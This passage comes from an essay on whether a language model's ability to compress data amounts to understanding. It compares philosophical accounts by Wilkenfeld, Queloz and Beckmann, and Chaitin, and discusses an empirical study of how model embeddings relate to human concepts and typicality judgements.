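Wilkenfeld thinks understanding doesn't always require knowing causes. There are no causes in mathematics, and knowing an event's effects can help us understand it. While writing his paper, he couldn't remember who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was or who killed him. But he knew that the assassination had set off the First World War, and from this he correctly inferred that the archduke was important and the assassins were foreigners. He grants that someone who asks why an event happened may be asking for its cause.

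None of these accounts requires contact with the things described, such as having seen a barometer. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues test systems on digits that stand for nothing, and they acknowledge the worry that tests based only on outputs may overlook semantic understanding. In Queloz and Beckmann's account, contact can matter only indirectly, through which data count as relevant. If a model had learned France and Japan under each other's names, only data from outside the text, such as a photograph of a road sign, would count against it. So someone who thinks understanding France takes more than text has to argue that the relevant data include more than text, and their definition leaves that open.

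### Understanding that resists principles

The opposite objection is that people can understand without compressing. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, couldn't be written down as rules. Master craftsmen and experienced judges seem to have understanding of this kind. So do chicken sexers, who can quickly tell male chicks from female ones but often can't say how.

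Queloz and Beckmann answer that what is hard to put into words can still be compressed. A mental model can consist of trained perception and habits of inference, like a grandmaster's feel for a position. A wise person doesn't store every detail of every quarrel she has settled, yet her judgement carries over to new ones, which they take as evidence that she has kept something shorter. They also count it as prediction when she anticipates which considerations will matter and which step will restore a friendship. They think the pull towards principles is strong in mathematical physics and weak in practical wisdom, with history somewhere in between. Historians have rough patterns of political and economic pressure that predict little but help with questions such as what would have happened if nobody had shot Franz Ferdinand.

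Competence can carry over to new cases without compression, though. A judge with a perfect memory could keep all 1,000 of her past cases in full and decide each new one like the most similar old one. Exemplar theory in psychology similarly holds that people classify things under ordinary concepts by comparing them with stored instances.

She would still compress in a different sense, because she can predict the next 1,000 cases better than chance, and a code based on her predictions would shorten the record of them. Compression of the data is therefore necessary for any understanding that shows up as prediction, but this is nearly trivial because it follows from the mathematics of codes. A compact model is necessary only for creatures with limited memories who have to teach one another.

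Wilkenfeld faces a similar objection, that his account penalises people with good memories. He replies that a person can both memorise something and know how to derive it. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, and he can also work out its entries by repeated addition. He also doesn't set a minimum for understanding. When he comes home late and says that a meeting ran long, his six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he is late, although she can't infer anything further. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can infer much more from the same sentence and so understands better.

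Queloz and Beckmann mention Achilles, whose competence in battle is robust but depends mostly on strength, speed and reflexes. They don't credit most of it to understanding, so it isn't a counterexample.

### Do people compress less than language models?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that people compress everyday concepts poorly, which is evidence against equating compression with understanding. They compared human judgements from three classic 1970s psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the embeddings of more than 40 models. Embeddings are the lists of numbers by which a model represents each word. In the psychology studies, people had judged how well items fit a category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

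First they grouped the items by how close their embeddings were and measured how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 with their initial embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layer. A version of BERT with 340 million weights, a small model trained to fill in missing words, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. So the models' groups roughly matched the broad human categories.

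The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues tested whether the embedding of "robin" was closer to that of "bird" than the embedding of a less typical bird was. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT.

They then scored each way of sorting the items by adding two quantities, with a lower total counting as better:

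- The number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With eight items, two groups of four reveal 1 of the 3 bits needed to pick one out, and four pairs reveal 2.
- The spread of the embeddings within each group, measured as the average squared distance from the group's centre.

A few large groups make the first number low and the second high. The groups formed from the models' embeddings had better totals than the human categories for every number of groups the researchers tried. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep "inefficient" concepts better suited to flexible reasoning.

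The comparison favours the models, however. The score measures spread between embeddings, and the researchers' standard sorting method minimises that spread. People sorted the items by what they know about birds and furniture, so it would be surprising if their categories scored better. The researchers also compared embeddings, not the models' answers, so a model might still pick the more typical bird if asked. They cite earlier work for the idea that human concepts support flexible reasoning, but this comparison doesn't measure flexibility.

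The score also measures a different kind of compression from Sutskever's. It had almost no correlation (−0.20) with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas the number of bits per character a model needs to encode text correlates closely with its test scores. A model can group words very compactly without predicting text better. The typicality finding is more useful here because it suggests that models can learn broad categories from text without the finer structure that people give them.

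### Which kind of understanding compression could support

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models, and compression bears on each of them differently.

Conceptual understanding means connecting many descriptions of a thing through one internal representation. One example is the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers also found a more abstract pattern that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Forming such a concept saves bits, because a model can apply what it has learned about one description to all the others. But the model will learn only the distinctions that help predict the next token, so it will miss any difference that never affects what people write, however important that difference is.

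State-of-the-world understanding means representing particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, as connections between concepts. Facts like this don't follow from anything simpler, so a model has to store them. For this kind of understanding, better compression mainly means knowing more facts.

Principled understanding means finding a rule that connects many facts, as the small network did when it replaced stored sums with rotations. Beckmann and Queloz link compression to this kind of understanding in particular, and Chaitin's definition fits this kind best, since a short rule replaces a long list. It is also what people mean when they say that a student has understood arithmetic instead of memorising it.

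A falling loss doesn't show how a model shortened its description of the data. With crime fiction, it could have learned the concept of an alibi, stored the names of famous murderers, or worked out how alibis fail. Beckmann and Queloz write that even models that find principles may combine several mechanisms for one task, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. They consider such understanding radically different from a person's.

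### What follows for a model that compresses superbly

A large model such as OLMo 3 greatly compresses its training text, even counting the size of its weights. By Chaitin's standard, it therefore comprehends the text to a high degree, because the words of the text are the facts that the weights help to calculate. By the same standard, it would comprehend the planets or murders that the text describes only if the shortest program for the words also contained a program for those things.

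Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues distinguish statistical compression from finding a program, so they would treat the model's low loss as weak evidence of understanding. They would ask it to produce short programs that generate unfamiliar sequences, and they think language models can improve at this only when combined with symbolic methods. A chatbot that writes and runs code may already be such a combination, in which case a better score wouldn't show that the model's weights had changed.

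Wilkenfeld defines understanding for people and doesn't say whether his definition applies to machines. If it does, a model understands more when it can answer more useful questions from fewer weights. A small model that reasons well about chemistry would then understand chemistry better than a much larger one that gives the same answers, even though the larger one might compress the internet better.

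Queloz and Beckmann would expect the model's understanding to be opaque, because its training rewarded only prediction. The structure behind the predictions determines whether the model understands the world or only the text, and Queloz and Beckmann's signs of understanding suggest how to look for that structure. For the detective novel, a tester could change one clue so that a different guest must be guilty, then check whether the model names the new culprit.
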